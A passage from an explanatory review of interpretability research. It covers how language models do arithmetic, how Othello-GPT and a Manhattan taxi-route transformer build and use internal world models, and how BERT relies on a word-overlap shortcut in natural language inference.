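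A model may also use more than one method. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) reports that heuristics describe how models compare quantities, but notes that exact computation may exist alongside them. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that such mixtures are normal in language models, and that the useful question is which mechanism handles a given task.

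### The same sum in other words

The neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found were active on bare sums such as "226 − 68 =". In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested three Llama 3 models on the same calculations written as symbols, word problems and Python code. Accuracy varied widely with the format. Llama3-8B got 75% of multiplications right in symbols, 97% in code and 65% in word problems.

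Even so, a core of the same neurons carried out the arithmetic in all three formats. The researchers took problems that a model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the activity of these shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80–85% of the multiplications, while copying randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

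Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from how the shared neurons are activated, rather than from a separate, worse circuit for each format. However, the copied activity came from late layers of a run that had already solved the same sum, so it may have just supplied the answer. The experiment shows that these neurons can determine the answer in each format, but it does not show what went wrong earlier in the failed runs. The heuristic labels also varied more across formats than the set of neurons did. For addition, 54% of the shared neurons received exactly the same labels in all three formats, and the average over the four operations was 31%.

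### Longer numbers

None of these experiments tested numbers much larger than those common in the models' training. Nikankin and colleagues mostly used numbers up to 300, and both their study and Kantamneni and Tegmark's were limited to answers that fit in a single token. There are signs that the mechanisms depend on the size of the numbers. In GPT-J, values along the main direction that represents size jump at 100, so the helix for two-digit numbers doesn't simply continue into three digits.

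Llama 3 has no token for a number above 999, so it must write longer answers in pieces, from left to right. But the first digit of a sum can depend on carries from the digits to its right, which is why the school method starts on the right. To write the first digit of 452 + 349, a model that works digit by digit must first compute whether the tens will produce a carry. The tens digits add up to only 9, but a carry from the units makes 10, so 1 carries into the hundreds and the answer is 801.

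Gemma 2 9B splits every number into single digits, so this problem arises even with three-digit answers. Baeumel and colleagues examined the model just before it wrote the first digit of a sum. Most of its neurons in the relevant layers depended on the hundreds, a smaller group depended on the tens for a few layers, and none depended on the units. They interpret this as the model looking one digit ahead to check for a carry. A model that does this would get most sums right but could fail on 452 + 349, where the carry into the hundreds starts in the units.

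Larger models make mistakes of this type. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked six models from 2024 and 2025 to add pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits and to write just the answer. Accuracy dropped as the numbers got longer, and most of the models already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. Two kinds of mistake explained 92% of the errors of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 88% of those of Claude Opus 4.1 and 63% of those of GPT-5:

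- In a close carry error, the model carries when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. Writing 701 or 791 for 452 + 349 would count.
- In a misalignment error, the model shifts one of the numbers sideways. It might add 555,555 and 123,456 as if the first number were 5,555,550.

Errors on close carries were roughly independent of one another. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability p, it gets all n of them right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. About a fifth of the columns in a random sum are close carries, so a 75-digit sum has around 15. A model that gets 1% of close carries wrong would get them all right in 86% of these sums, and one that gets 5% wrong would do so in only 46%. A model can therefore fail often on long sums even when its method for each column is nearly perfect.

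The misalignments depended on how the model splits numbers into tokens. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which appear to group digits in threes, most often shifted a number by three places. The Gemini models, which appear to read single digits, usually shifted it by one. GPT-5 also groups digits in threes and was more accurate when the numbers' length was a multiple of three, which leaves no shorter group at the end.

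Bie and colleagues studied only outputs, so their results don't show that a bag of heuristics caused the errors. The mistakes look more like column addition with faulty carrying and alignment than like a size estimate applied outside its range. That fits the separate digit groups that Baeumel and colleagues found in smaller models, but nobody in these studies traced a long sum through a network's neurons. Nikankin and colleagues warn that models with single-digit tokens may work differently from the ones they examined.

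These limits apply when a model answers without written steps or tools. If it writes out column addition step by step, each pass only has to add two digits and a carry, which the heuristics can easily handle, and the written steps supply the general procedure. A model with access to a calculator or a programming language can avoid the problem almost entirely. When Bie and colleagues allowed Gemini 2.5 Pro to run code, it usually wrote a short Python script and was far more accurate on long numbers. Its remaining errors came from sums where it ran no code or miscopied the result.

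## Othello-GPT and its many local rules

Othello-GPT is much smaller than the language models in the previous section and only predicts moves in the board game Othello, which makes its heuristics easier to study. Predicting legal moves is easier for a network that keeps track of the board. Researchers call an internal representation of the situation behind the data, in this case the state of the board, a world model. Othello-GPT has a world model, but seems to build it largely from narrow rules, many of them tied to particular squares.

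### The game and the network

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour. Every trapped disc then changes colour.

The board has rows A to H and columns 1 to 8. The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. If black opens on C5, the black discs on C5 and E5 trap the white disc on D5, which turns black. White now has only the disc on E4 and can play C4, C6 or E6.

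In Othello, a disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who owns each square. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with eight layers and 25 million parameters only on move lists from 20 million games of random legal moves. The lists didn't describe the rules or the board, or indicate that C5 is next to D5. In new games, the network's top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network.

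Li and colleagues also trained a copy on data that excluded all games opening on C5, a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, so it can't have relied on memorized games. But this is a mild test of unfamiliar inputs, because different orders of moves can lead to the same board. Most small arrangements of discs that arise after C5 probably arise after the other openings too, so a network with a separate rule for each arrangement could also pass.

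### Reading and editing the board

Li and colleagues first tried to read the board with linear probes that classified each square as black, white or empty. The probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares. A probe with an extra layer of neurons reduced the error rate to 1.7%, which suggested that the network stored the board in a complicated form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that Othello-GPT represents discs relative to the player about to move. A black disc is "mine" on black's turns and "yours" on white's. With these labels, a linear probe classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly.

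Both teams edited this board to test whether the network uses it. Suppose that after black opens on C5, a researcher changes D5 back to white in the network's internal state. On the edited board, white's legal moves would be B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5, and C6 would become illegal. No real game can reach this position, because black's first move always flips a disc.

Nanda and colleagues made edits of this kind by adding the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the residual stream. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. Across 1,000 test positions, they found an average of 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the edits. The edits worked even on boards that legal play can't produce, so the part of the network that turns a board into moves works on some out-of-distribution positions.

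However, the network may not always need the full board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, the correct legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board. Most empty squares are likely to be legal moves late in the game, so simpler rules may be enough. Editing the network's internal representation of the board still changed its predictions at this stage, which suggests that it has more than one way to find legal moves.

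Whether a network uses a board depends on the rules of the game. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, trained the same kind of transformer on Othello and three simpler versions. Two of the simpler versions let a player place a disc next to any disc of the same colour, and in two, discs never flipped. The researchers then tried to read the board with linear probes and to change the colour of one disc with three editing methods.

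| Where a player can move | Do discs flip? | Probe score | Best edit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the move traps a disc | Yes | 0.98 | +0.83 |
| Next to a disc of the same colour | Yes | 0.95 | +0.66 |
| Next to a disc of the same colour | No | 0.99 | −0.03 |
| Where the move traps a disc | No | 1.00 | −0.93 |

A probe score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the most common state of each square. The edit score is +1 if the predictions match the edited board and −1 if they match the original one.

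The board was easy to read in all four networks, but the edits failed in both games without flips. In the last game in the table, every square always ends up with the same colour, so the network doesn't need to represent colour separately. Brodjian and colleagues suggest that training only pushes a network to keep the smallest summary of the past that is enough for prediction. Under the full rules of Othello, few summaries are simpler than the board. The third game doesn't fit this account as well, because its legal moves still depend on colour. An edit did work there, but only when the researchers fitted it to a single move number.

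### Rules for particular squares

Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it has to do much of the work of computing the board in parallel. The obvious method is to replay the game one move at a time, using each board to compute the next, but Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need about 60 layers to do this for a full game.

In July 2024, a group of researchers published an interim report on how it does this. Their best guess was that the network computes the board with many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. One of their examples was L1N421 (neuron 421 in layer 1, counting from 0). Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, summarize its rule: if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 now belong to that player.

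The rule is often correct. Suppose white plays A4 with black discs on B4 and C4 and a white disc on D4. The move traps both black discs, so B4, C4 and D4 are now all white. But the rule ignores the colours of the discs. If the whole column below A4 is black, and A4 was legal only because it trapped discs along the top row, then B4 and C4 stay black. The neuron still pushes the network's internal representation of those squares towards white. According to the report, later layers correct such errors, but the network then takes longer to reach the right board.

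The rule also doesn't apply one column to the right, where the network needs another rule for A5, B5 and C5. A unified algorithm would use the same flipping procedure everywhere.

The step from the board to the legal moves looks similar. In Othello, 1,036 arrangements of discs along a line can make a move legal. For about 75% of them, the researchers found a neuron in layers 4 to 6 that was active almost exactly when that arrangement, or another one allowing the same move, was on the board. Other neurons responded mainly to the number of moves played so far, which helps predict legal moves because corners and edges are rarely legal early in the game.

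The report didn't rule out that the network also contains a compact algorithm. Some readers objected that even an ordinary program for checking Othello moves would look like a mass of unrelated local checks if it ran them all at once. If one short description could generate all the rules, they might still count as an algorithm, much as a chain of full adders does. This is a good objection to calling the second stage a bag of heuristics, because a correct program would also need to check those 1,036 arrangements. It is less convincing for L1N421, because a correct program would check the colours.

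### How much the rules explain

Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, which predicts the neuron's activity from the answers to up to four successive yes-or-no questions, such as whether B4 is empty. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Replacing well-described neurons with their trees' outputs left the network's accuracy high, while removing those neurons reduced it sharply.

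The researchers also tested whether the trees describe what the neurons do. For each square, they chose two arrangements that make a move there legal, one on a diagonal and one along a row or column. They removed the neurons that, according to the trees, respond to one of the two. If the trees are right, this should make the model worse at predicting the move when only that arrangement makes it legal, and have little effect when only the other one does.

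The results supported the trees, but the removal often suppressed the move only partly. On the 48 squares outside the centre of the board, the move lost more than 90% of its probability in 34% of the targeted cases and 8% of the control cases. It lost more than 99% in 7.7% of the targeted cases and 0.8% of the control cases. In the remaining two thirds or so of the targeted cases, the move kept at least a tenth of its probability. Singh and colleagues conclude that the network has other ways of predicting these moves, which their method misses.

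That leaves more than half of the neurons in layer 5 without a good description. Some may follow rules too long for the trees. For example, a move that traps four discs depends on six squares, and four questions can't check them all. Others may not follow local rules. Singh and colleagues cite 2025 work by Jim Maar, who found circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to later ones across the whole board. So "bag of heuristics" is a good description of a large part of Othello-GPT, but probably not all.

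### Which positions the network treats as the same

A different approach is to leave the network's neurons alone and study how it learns something new. A learner with little data has to fall back on assumptions about which cases are alike, and these assumptions are its inductive bias. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, developed an inductive bias probe to measure them. For Othello, it works like this:

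1. Give every board a random label, 0 or 1, so that all move lists leading to the same board have the same label.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network (train it further) to predict the labels, using only 100 examples.
3. Record the labels it predicts for other move lists.
4. Repeat with new random labels, 100 times in all.

If the network generalizes by board, it should always give the same label to two lists of moves that lead to the same board, while the labels for lists that lead to different boards should match only by chance.

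A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves made the network worse at telling different boards apart.

The network was worse at telling two boards apart when they had the same legal next moves (a score of 0.46) than when they didn't (0.63). Vafa and colleagues conclude that it tends to group boards by their legal next moves. Similarly, when they fine-tuned Mamba, a different type of network, to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the right one.

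This result and the successful edits can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Brodjian and colleagues found that editing the board works in the middle layers but fails in the last ones, where the network computes legal moves. Fine-tuning on 100 examples may mostly pick up the information that is easiest to read from those last layers. The board information is still useful for new tasks. When Vafa and colleagues trained transformers to judge whether there were more black or white discs, previous Othello training raised accuracy from 75% to 96%. Their inductive bias test also covered only the first ten moves of a game, so it provides little evidence about later positions.

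They ran a similar test on planetary orbits. A transformer trained on 10 million simulated sequences predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, even in solar systems it hadn't seen. The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of gravity between a planet and its sun. According to Newton's law, this force is proportional to

m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. A program that searches for formulas found a different one for each of five samples of the network's predictions. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which ignores both the distance and the other mass. When a simple model received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law all five times.

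A network can predict orbits without Newton's law, as Kepler did from their geometry before Newton explained them. Vafa and colleagues write that the transformer behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because a search for a formula that fits the data will return one for almost any set of numbers. The experiment shows that the network's predictions of force don't follow Newton's law, but it doesn't show that the network contains five other laws.

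### Two games in one network

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, found that a network trained on two games with different rules mostly doesn't build a separate module for each. They trained transformers about the size of Othello-GPT on pairs of games, one of which was usually standard Othello. In a variant called NoMidFlip, only the two outermost discs in a trapped line flip. In another, DelFlank, players can move next to any of their own discs, and trapped discs are removed from the board.

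The networks used largely the same internal board for both games. Probes trained on standard Othello could edit the board in the other game almost as well as probes trained on that game, even when the other game was DelFlank, whose rules are very different.

A short sequence of moves is often legal in both standard Othello and NoMidFlip but leads to different boards. Chawla and colleagues traced how the network selects the rules to apply. About halfway through the network, a block of neurons marks the squares where the two games differ, and an attention head in the next layer passes this information on.

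The researchers tested this circuit on move lists that fit both games. Normally, 48% of the probability that the network gave to moves legal in just one game went to standard Othello moves. Pushing the circuit towards standard Othello raised this to 68%, and pushing it towards NoMidFlip lowered it to 1%. Removing the circuit reduced the total probability of legal moves only from 99.9% to 96.4%, but made moves legal only in the wrong game about 100 times more likely. The circuit is a small functional module that matters mainly when the two sets of rules conflict, so ordinary accuracy tests could easily miss it.

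The pairing with DelFlank shows what happens on unfamiliar inputs. Chawla and colleagues expected about 19 out of 20 million random DelFlank games to still be legal in standard Othello at move 10, and at most one after move 12. Longer move lists that are legal in both games are therefore out of distribution for DelFlank.

On these lists, probes read the standard Othello board from the network with about 99% accuracy, but the DelFlank board with only 67%. Pushing the network towards DelFlank in layer 2 raised the DelFlank accuracy to 77% and made DelFlank moves more likely. The same push in layer 5 had almost no effect on the predicted moves, which suggests that the network settles on one game early. Given the training data, such a list almost certainly comes from standard Othello, so that is the most likely guess. But if a DelFlank game produced the same list, the network would continue it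 by the wrong rules.

### Illegal moves

Othello-GPT's error rate of 0.01% applies when it picks its most likely move. When a program instead samples moves from the network's probabilities, it sometimes plays an unlikely one, and it has many chances to do so over a whole game. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, generated 1,000 games this way. Only about one move in 500 was illegal, but 115 of the games contained an illegal move.

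An illegal move is an out-of-distribution input for a network trained only on legal games. Cao and colleagues studied its effects by replacing one move in a legal game with a move to an occupied square, a move that traps nothing, or a move that only the other player could make. A linear probe on layer 5 could usually detect the change, scoring the illegal move higher than a legal one in 94% of comparisons.

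The researchers also tried a detector that needs no examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the network's internal state shifts from one move to the next, and treats unusually small shifts as suspicious. It ranked the illegal move as more suspicious than a legal one 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Applying it to features extracted from the network's activity, rather than to the raw activity, raised the figure to about 75%. Because the researchers inserted the illegal moves themselves, these scores don't show how well either method would catch the network's own mistakes.

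The training data also affect how well a network handles unusual games. Cao and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on a version of Othello-GPT trained on about 110,000 championship games instead of millions of random ones. When the experimenters replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal moves, most of the resulting games became invalid. The network trained on random games didn't have this problem. Strong players avoid most legal moves, so their games contain far fewer kinds of position than random games do.

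## A network trained on Manhattan taxi routes

The experiment on championship Othello games comes from *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which was mainly about taxis. The researchers trained transformers to give directions through Manhattan and concluded that even the best had an incoherent map. Two years later, other researchers examined the internal states of one of these networks and found an accurate map. The network's failures on unfamiliar rides seem to come largely from losing track of where the taxi is.

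Any network has to memorize which streets leave each intersection, because no rule generates a city's streets the way one flipping rule covers the whole Othello board. The network can store each street once and use it on every ride, or it can learn which turns usually follow particular sequences of earlier turns.

### The routes and the usual tests

Vafa and colleagues represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections connected by 9,846 streets. Each training example gave an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions such as N, NW and E, followed by a token for the end of the ride. The examples didn't name the intersections along the way. One network learned from the shortest routes between real pickup and dropoff points, and a second from the shortest routes with simulated traffic. A third, with 1.5 billion parameters, learned from 91 million random walks.

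All three networks did well on the usual tests. For new pairs of origin and destination, 96–99% of their routes were valid, and their top-ranked next turn was legal more than 99% of the time. A linear probe identified the taxi's current intersection with 99% accuracy in the random-walk network and just over 90% in the other two.

Producing legal next moves can be weak evidence of a world model, as Vafa and colleagues show with an imaginary game. Players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes legal moves in more than 99% of positions because the columns are almost never full.

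### Two routes to the same corner

Suppose one taxi drives north and then east, while another starts at the same place and drives east and then north. On a simple grid, they end at the same corner. If they also have the same destination, anything the first taxi can legally do next, the second can do too. The compression test checks whether the network treats the two routes alike:

1. Give the network the first route and sample 30 complete continuations, using only turns with a probability above 1%.
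2. Give it the second route, followed by each of those continuations.
3. Pass the pair only if every turn in every continuation again has a probability above 1%.

The distinction test uses routes that end at different corners. If the second taxi instead drives north twice, it might reach a corner with no street going east. "East" is legal only after the first route, and the network's predictions should reflect this. The test measures recall, the share of real differences that the network's predictions reproduce, and precision, the share of differences in its predictions that are real.

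The random-walk network had nearly perfect distinction scores but passed the compression test only half the time. The test is strict because a pair fails if even one of its 1,500 predictions (30 continuations of 50 turns each) fails. If each prediction independently had a 1 in 2,000 chance of failing, only 47% of pairs would pass.

The results also depend on the 1% threshold, which Balogh and Jelasity (2026) criticize as ad hoc in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*. When Vafa and colleagues varied it, the random-walk network's compression score ranged from 0.16 with a threshold of 10% to 0.99 with a threshold of one in a million. At one in a million, the network accepted so much that its distinction recall fell to 0.11. But with a threshold of 0.01%, it scored 0.79 on compression and at least 0.97 on both parts of the distinction test.

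### The rebuilt map and the detours

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's outputs. They had the network generate a ride between each of 6,400 random pairs of intersections, then used a program to work out which streets would make those rides possible. The program added a street only when a turn was impossible on the real map. The resulting map included streets labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross others.

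As a control, the researchers took correct rides and changed one turn at random in some of them, to match the network's error rate. The map rebuilt from these rides was much closer to the real one than the network's was, so isolated random mistakes don't explain the errors in the network's map. Those errors could still come from a network that has the right map but sometimes loses track of its position, because its later turns may then fit a different part of the city.

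In the detour test, the experimenters replaced some of the network's turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest, always leaving a possible route to the destination. The table shows how Vafa and colleagues' three networks did on this test and the other two.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (precision / recall) | Valid rides with no detours | 10% of turns replaced | 75% of turns replaced |
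|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 / 0.20 | 99% | 6% | 0% |
| Shortest routes with traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 / 0.24 | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 51% |

The random-walk network still completed 93% of rides when half of its turns were replaced. Its failures became clear only under a more extreme test, so it is the most interesting of the three networks to examine internally.

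### The map inside the network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, averaged the random-walk network's residual stream over many visits to each intersection and subtracted the overall average. This gave one direction per intersection. They could then identify the taxi's location on new rides by finding the closest average. For 99.6% of intersections, this method was right at least 90% of the time.

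That result alone adds little, since a probe in the original study had already read the position with 99% accuracy, and a network may not use the information that a probe can read from it. Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 chess networks and found that in most of them, the board that a probe could read had no causal role in choosing moves.

Beckmann and colleagues therefore tested whether the network uses its representation of the taxi's position by editing that representation. Suppose the goal is one block east of corner X and one block north of corner T. A taxi arriving at X should turn east. The researchers subtracted the residual-stream direction for X and added the one for T, which should make the network choose north, as if the taxi were at T. In 200 such scenes, the edit produced the intended turn 93% of the time, compared with 8% for edits using random intersections and 0% with no edit.

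The directions also contain information about streets. When the researchers converted each intersection's direction directly into scores for the next turn, they recovered the exact set of legal turns for 99.4% of intersections. To test whether the network also represents where each street leads, they added an intersection's direction, gave the network a turn, and checked which intersection's direction grew most. The correct neighbour came first for 76.6% of streets and was in the top five for 93.3%. Linear probes predicted the next intersection correctly 89.2% of the time at intersections left out of their training.

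The evidence for streets is good but weaker than the evidence for intersections. In a smaller network that Beckmann and colleagues trained themselves, results on the first of the two street tests got worse late in training while navigation improved. So if this test doesn't detect a street, the street may still be in the map.

### Position and direction

The network keeps a running estimate of its position instead of working it out from the full list of turns. On rides of 27 to 34 turns, removing the positions encoded at earlier steps reduced the accuracy of reading the current position from 99.8% to 14.8%. Keeping only the last six of those earlier positions brought accuracy back to 91.7%. Removing information about the earlier turns had almost no effect.

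A separate component, which Beckmann and colleagues call the goal compass, represents the direction from the taxi to its destination as an angle on a circle. They could read this angle with a median error of 18°. When they held it at a chosen direction for 12 turns, the taxi went that way, again with a median error of 18°.

Removing the compass left at least 99.5% of turns legal, but the share of rides that reached a goal 18 to 32 turns away fell from 94% to 23%. Removing a random component of the same size made no difference. The compass is therefore a functional module, although the evidence is only a single dissociation. The two networks trained on shortest routes add some support, because they also have a compass that researchers can steer, even though their maps are much poorer.

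The parts also develop at different times. After 1% of training, the smaller network's directions already encoded the full set of legal turns for 98% of intersections, but only 22% of intersections were identified correctly at least 90% of the time.

### How overlapping intersections interfere

The map has 4,516 intersection directions, but the residual stream has only 1,600 dimensions, and 244 of them hold 90% of the variation between intersections. The network therefore stores the intersections in superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that superposition has a drawback called interference, in which reading one feature also picks up any other active feature whose direction overlaps with it.

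In the taxi network, the average angle between an intersection's direction and the nearest other intersection's direction is 48°, whereas directions with no overlap are 90° apart. The cosine of 48° is about 0.67, so if the taxi is at corner A and the network represents this with a strength of 300, a corner B whose direction is 48° away also gets a reading of about 200, which is 100 less than A's. If the signal for A weakens to 150, the gap shrinks to 50, and a smaller disturbance is enough to put B ahead. When B is ahead, the network favours turns that are legal at B.

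Such a mistake is often harmless. Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions, so a turn that is legal at B is usually legal at A, and the network can recover its position from the previous few steps. Vafa and colleagues' inductive bias probe detected a similar grouping in Othello networks, where they treated it as a weakness, but here it makes mistakes less harmful.

According to Beckmann and colleagues, problems arise when the position signal is too weak or the background activity, which they call noise, is too strong. The signal is weaker when the destination is far away. Changing only the destination, from a near one to a far one, weakened it in 87% of cases. Noise increases as the ride gets longer. The signal normally strengthens over a ride, but it drops sharply if the taxi has taken at least 60 turns and still has at least 20 to go.

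The late-and-far situation is rare in training because a typical training ride starts only nine turns from its goal. The typical distance is 32 turns in the rides used to rebuild the map, which Beckmann and colleagues call the stress test. The situation makes up 0.1% of states on familiar rides and 5.4% in the stress test. The network made an illegal turn on 8.5% of stress-test rides, and the late-and-far situation accounts for 57% of those failures.

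Beckmann and colleagues sorted nearly all of these illegal turns into four types:

- In 25% of cases, the network mistook the corner for another with an overlapping direction.
- In 24%, the correct corner was still the strongest, but activity for other corners made an illegal turn more likely.
- In 29%, the signal was so weak that the leading corner had almost no overlap with the correct one.
- In 16%, a feature that promotes giving up was active, and the noise was unusually high.

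So interference between overlapping intersections explains about half of the failures well. The 29% look more like a general breakdown of the position signal, which the researchers describe as outside the range where superposition is the issue.

That breakdown is more common under forced detours, where it accounts for 49% of illegal turns. In a rerun of the detour test, the network made an illegal turn on 25.6% of 10,000 rides and stopped in the wrong place on another 10.7%. A single forced turn didn't disturb the position signal more than an ordinary turn did. But the forced turns usually led away from the goal, and after 60 turns the taxi was typically still about 30 turns from it.

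Interference can also cause errors in other kinds of network. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports that in experiments on toy models and image classifiers, overlap between features was enough to make a network vulnerable to inputs designed to fool it. The experiments don't show that overlap is necessary, and other weaknesses may matter more in larger networks.

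### Repairing the position signal

If this explanation is right, repairing the position signal should prevent illegal turns. Beckmann and colleagues edited the network's state just before an illegal turn and measured how much the probability of illegal turns fell. Strengthening the signal for the correct position reduced that probability by 56% when an overlapping corner had taken over, and by 75% when the signal had broken down. Clearing the noise reduced it by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure. Weakening the signal and adding noise caused illegal turns in states where the network had correctly represented its position.

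They then reinforced the correct position after every turn of a ride, with these results:

| Test | Without reinforcement | With reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Stress rides with no illegal turn | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Detour rides that reach the goal | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 |

This repair prevented about two thirds of the failures on stress rides, but only about a quarter of those on detour rides. A weak position signal is an important cause, but most detour failures remain unexplained.

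The repairs also use information the network may have lost, because the researchers looked up the taxi's true position on the map. Each intersection's direction already favours that intersection's legal turns, so adding enough of the correct direction might prevent illegal turns whatever their cause. Removing the noise is better evidence because it adds no position signal, although the researchers still needed the true position to separate signal from noise.

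Beckmann and colleagues also explain the low compression score. They examined 146 pairs of routes, of which 94 failed the test. In every pair, the network's internal state after each route encoded the correct shared corner. In another experiment, they kept the routes fixed and changed only the destination. The score fell from 0.98 when the destination was at most four turns away to 0.17 when it was more than 60 turns away, but the position at the end of the routes could still be read almost perfectly from the internal state. The low scores therefore reflected problems later in the ride rather than a failure to track where the two routes ended.

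A high score doesn't always indicate good performance either, because a network can make the same wrong predictions after two different routes. Early in training, the smaller network scored 0.40 although fewer than 2% of its stress rides avoided illegal turns.

### A good map with unreliable navigation

Vafa and colleagues were right that a network can predict the next turn accurately and still have serious weaknesses, and their tests found real ones. Their conclusion about the map also largely holds for the two networks trained on shortest routes. Using one method, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify 99.6% of intersections in the random-walk network, but only 12.7% and 17.1% in the other two. These figures depend partly on the method, since linear probes read the position much better.

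The random-walk network's failed rides, however, didn't show that its map was bad. An illegal turn can result from a wrong map, a wrong position on a correct map, or a mistake in choosing the turn. All three can produce the same output, so a failure on an unfamiliar ride doesn't show which part failed. An accurate map doesn't guarantee reliable navigation either. Someone who had checked the map only on familiar rides would have had no reason to expect illegal turns on 8.5% of stress rides.

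Reliability can also improve without a clearly better map. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained smaller networks on the same random walks, with six passes through the data instead of one. When random legal turns replaced 75% of the network's choices, an ordinary smaller network completed 85% of rides, compared with 74% for the original. A smaller network that also learned to predict its own next internal state completed 95%. Beckmann and colleagues found that intersections were about equally readable in all three networks, but under the stress test the original lost its position on 1.52% of steps, compared with 0.56% and 0.24% for the smaller networks. The smaller networks differed from the original in size and length of training, so it isn't clear which change helped.

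The choice of training routes seems to matter most for the map. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern on small grids. A network trained on random walks formed a map-like representation of its position by layer 8 and no longer depended on the earlier directions after that. Networks trained to find shortest paths depended on those directions in every layer. On larger grids than those in training, the random-walk network still predicted 98.3% of steps correctly, while one shortest-path network solved only 3.6% of routes from one edge to the other. The networks differed in task as well as training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

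Even the random walks used to train the taxi network included few that were still far from their goal late in the ride. Beckmann and colleagues suggest adding more such rides to the training data. If their explanation is right, the position signal should then stay strong late in these rides, and most of the illegal turns should disappear.

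## BERT and the word-overlap shortcut

Like the taxi networks trained on shortest routes, language models that compare sentences can do well on ordinary tests but fail on unfamiliar inputs. The best-studied example is BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. It is small and old by current standards, but researchers have trained many copies of it and examined the internal workings of some. Their results bear on whether developers can fix a shortcut by deleting the parts of the network that implement it.

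### Testing for the shortcut

In natural language inference, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels how they are related. The correct label is "entailment" if the premise implies the hypothesis, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" otherwise. Researchers first train BERT on large amounts of ordinary text and then fine-tune it for this task, usually on a dataset called MNLI.

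McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models did well on MNLI by answering "entailment" whenever all the words in the hypothesis also appear in the premise. This heuristic gives the right answer for the premise "The president was advised by the doctor" and the hypothesis "The doctor advised the president". It fails when the premise is "The doctor advised the president" and the hypothesis is "The president advised the doctor". MNLI's training set has 2,158 examples that support the heuristic and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a second simple rule could handle them.

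The researchers built a test called HANS, which consists of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. It targets the word-overlap rule and two narrower versions of it:

| Heuristic | What it treats as implied by the premise | A pair on which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any sentence made from the premise's words | The doctor advised the president → The president advised the doctor |
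| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of words in the premise | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced |
| Constituent | Any complete phrase or clause in the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept |

The heuristics give the right answer on half the pairs and the wrong answer on the rest. HANS counts both "neutral" and "contradiction" as "not entailed", so guessing would score 50%.

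BERT and three older models were almost always right where the heuristics work. Where the heuristics fail, accuracy was mostly below 10%, and BERT got every pair with swapped subjects and objects wrong. BERT did have some information about grammar, since it does well on tests of subject-verb agreement, which require telling subjects from objects. Adding HANS-like examples to the training data made the failures less severe, so much of the problem came from training on MNLI, which rewarded the heuristics.

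Word overlap is hard to remove as a clue, even when a dataset's creators try. *SEA-NLI* (2026) presents a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures that was filtered to reduce this problem. Guessing the label from word overlap alone was still right for 54% of the normal version and 40% of a harder one, whereas random guessing among the three labels would be right about a third of the time.

### A hundred copies of BERT

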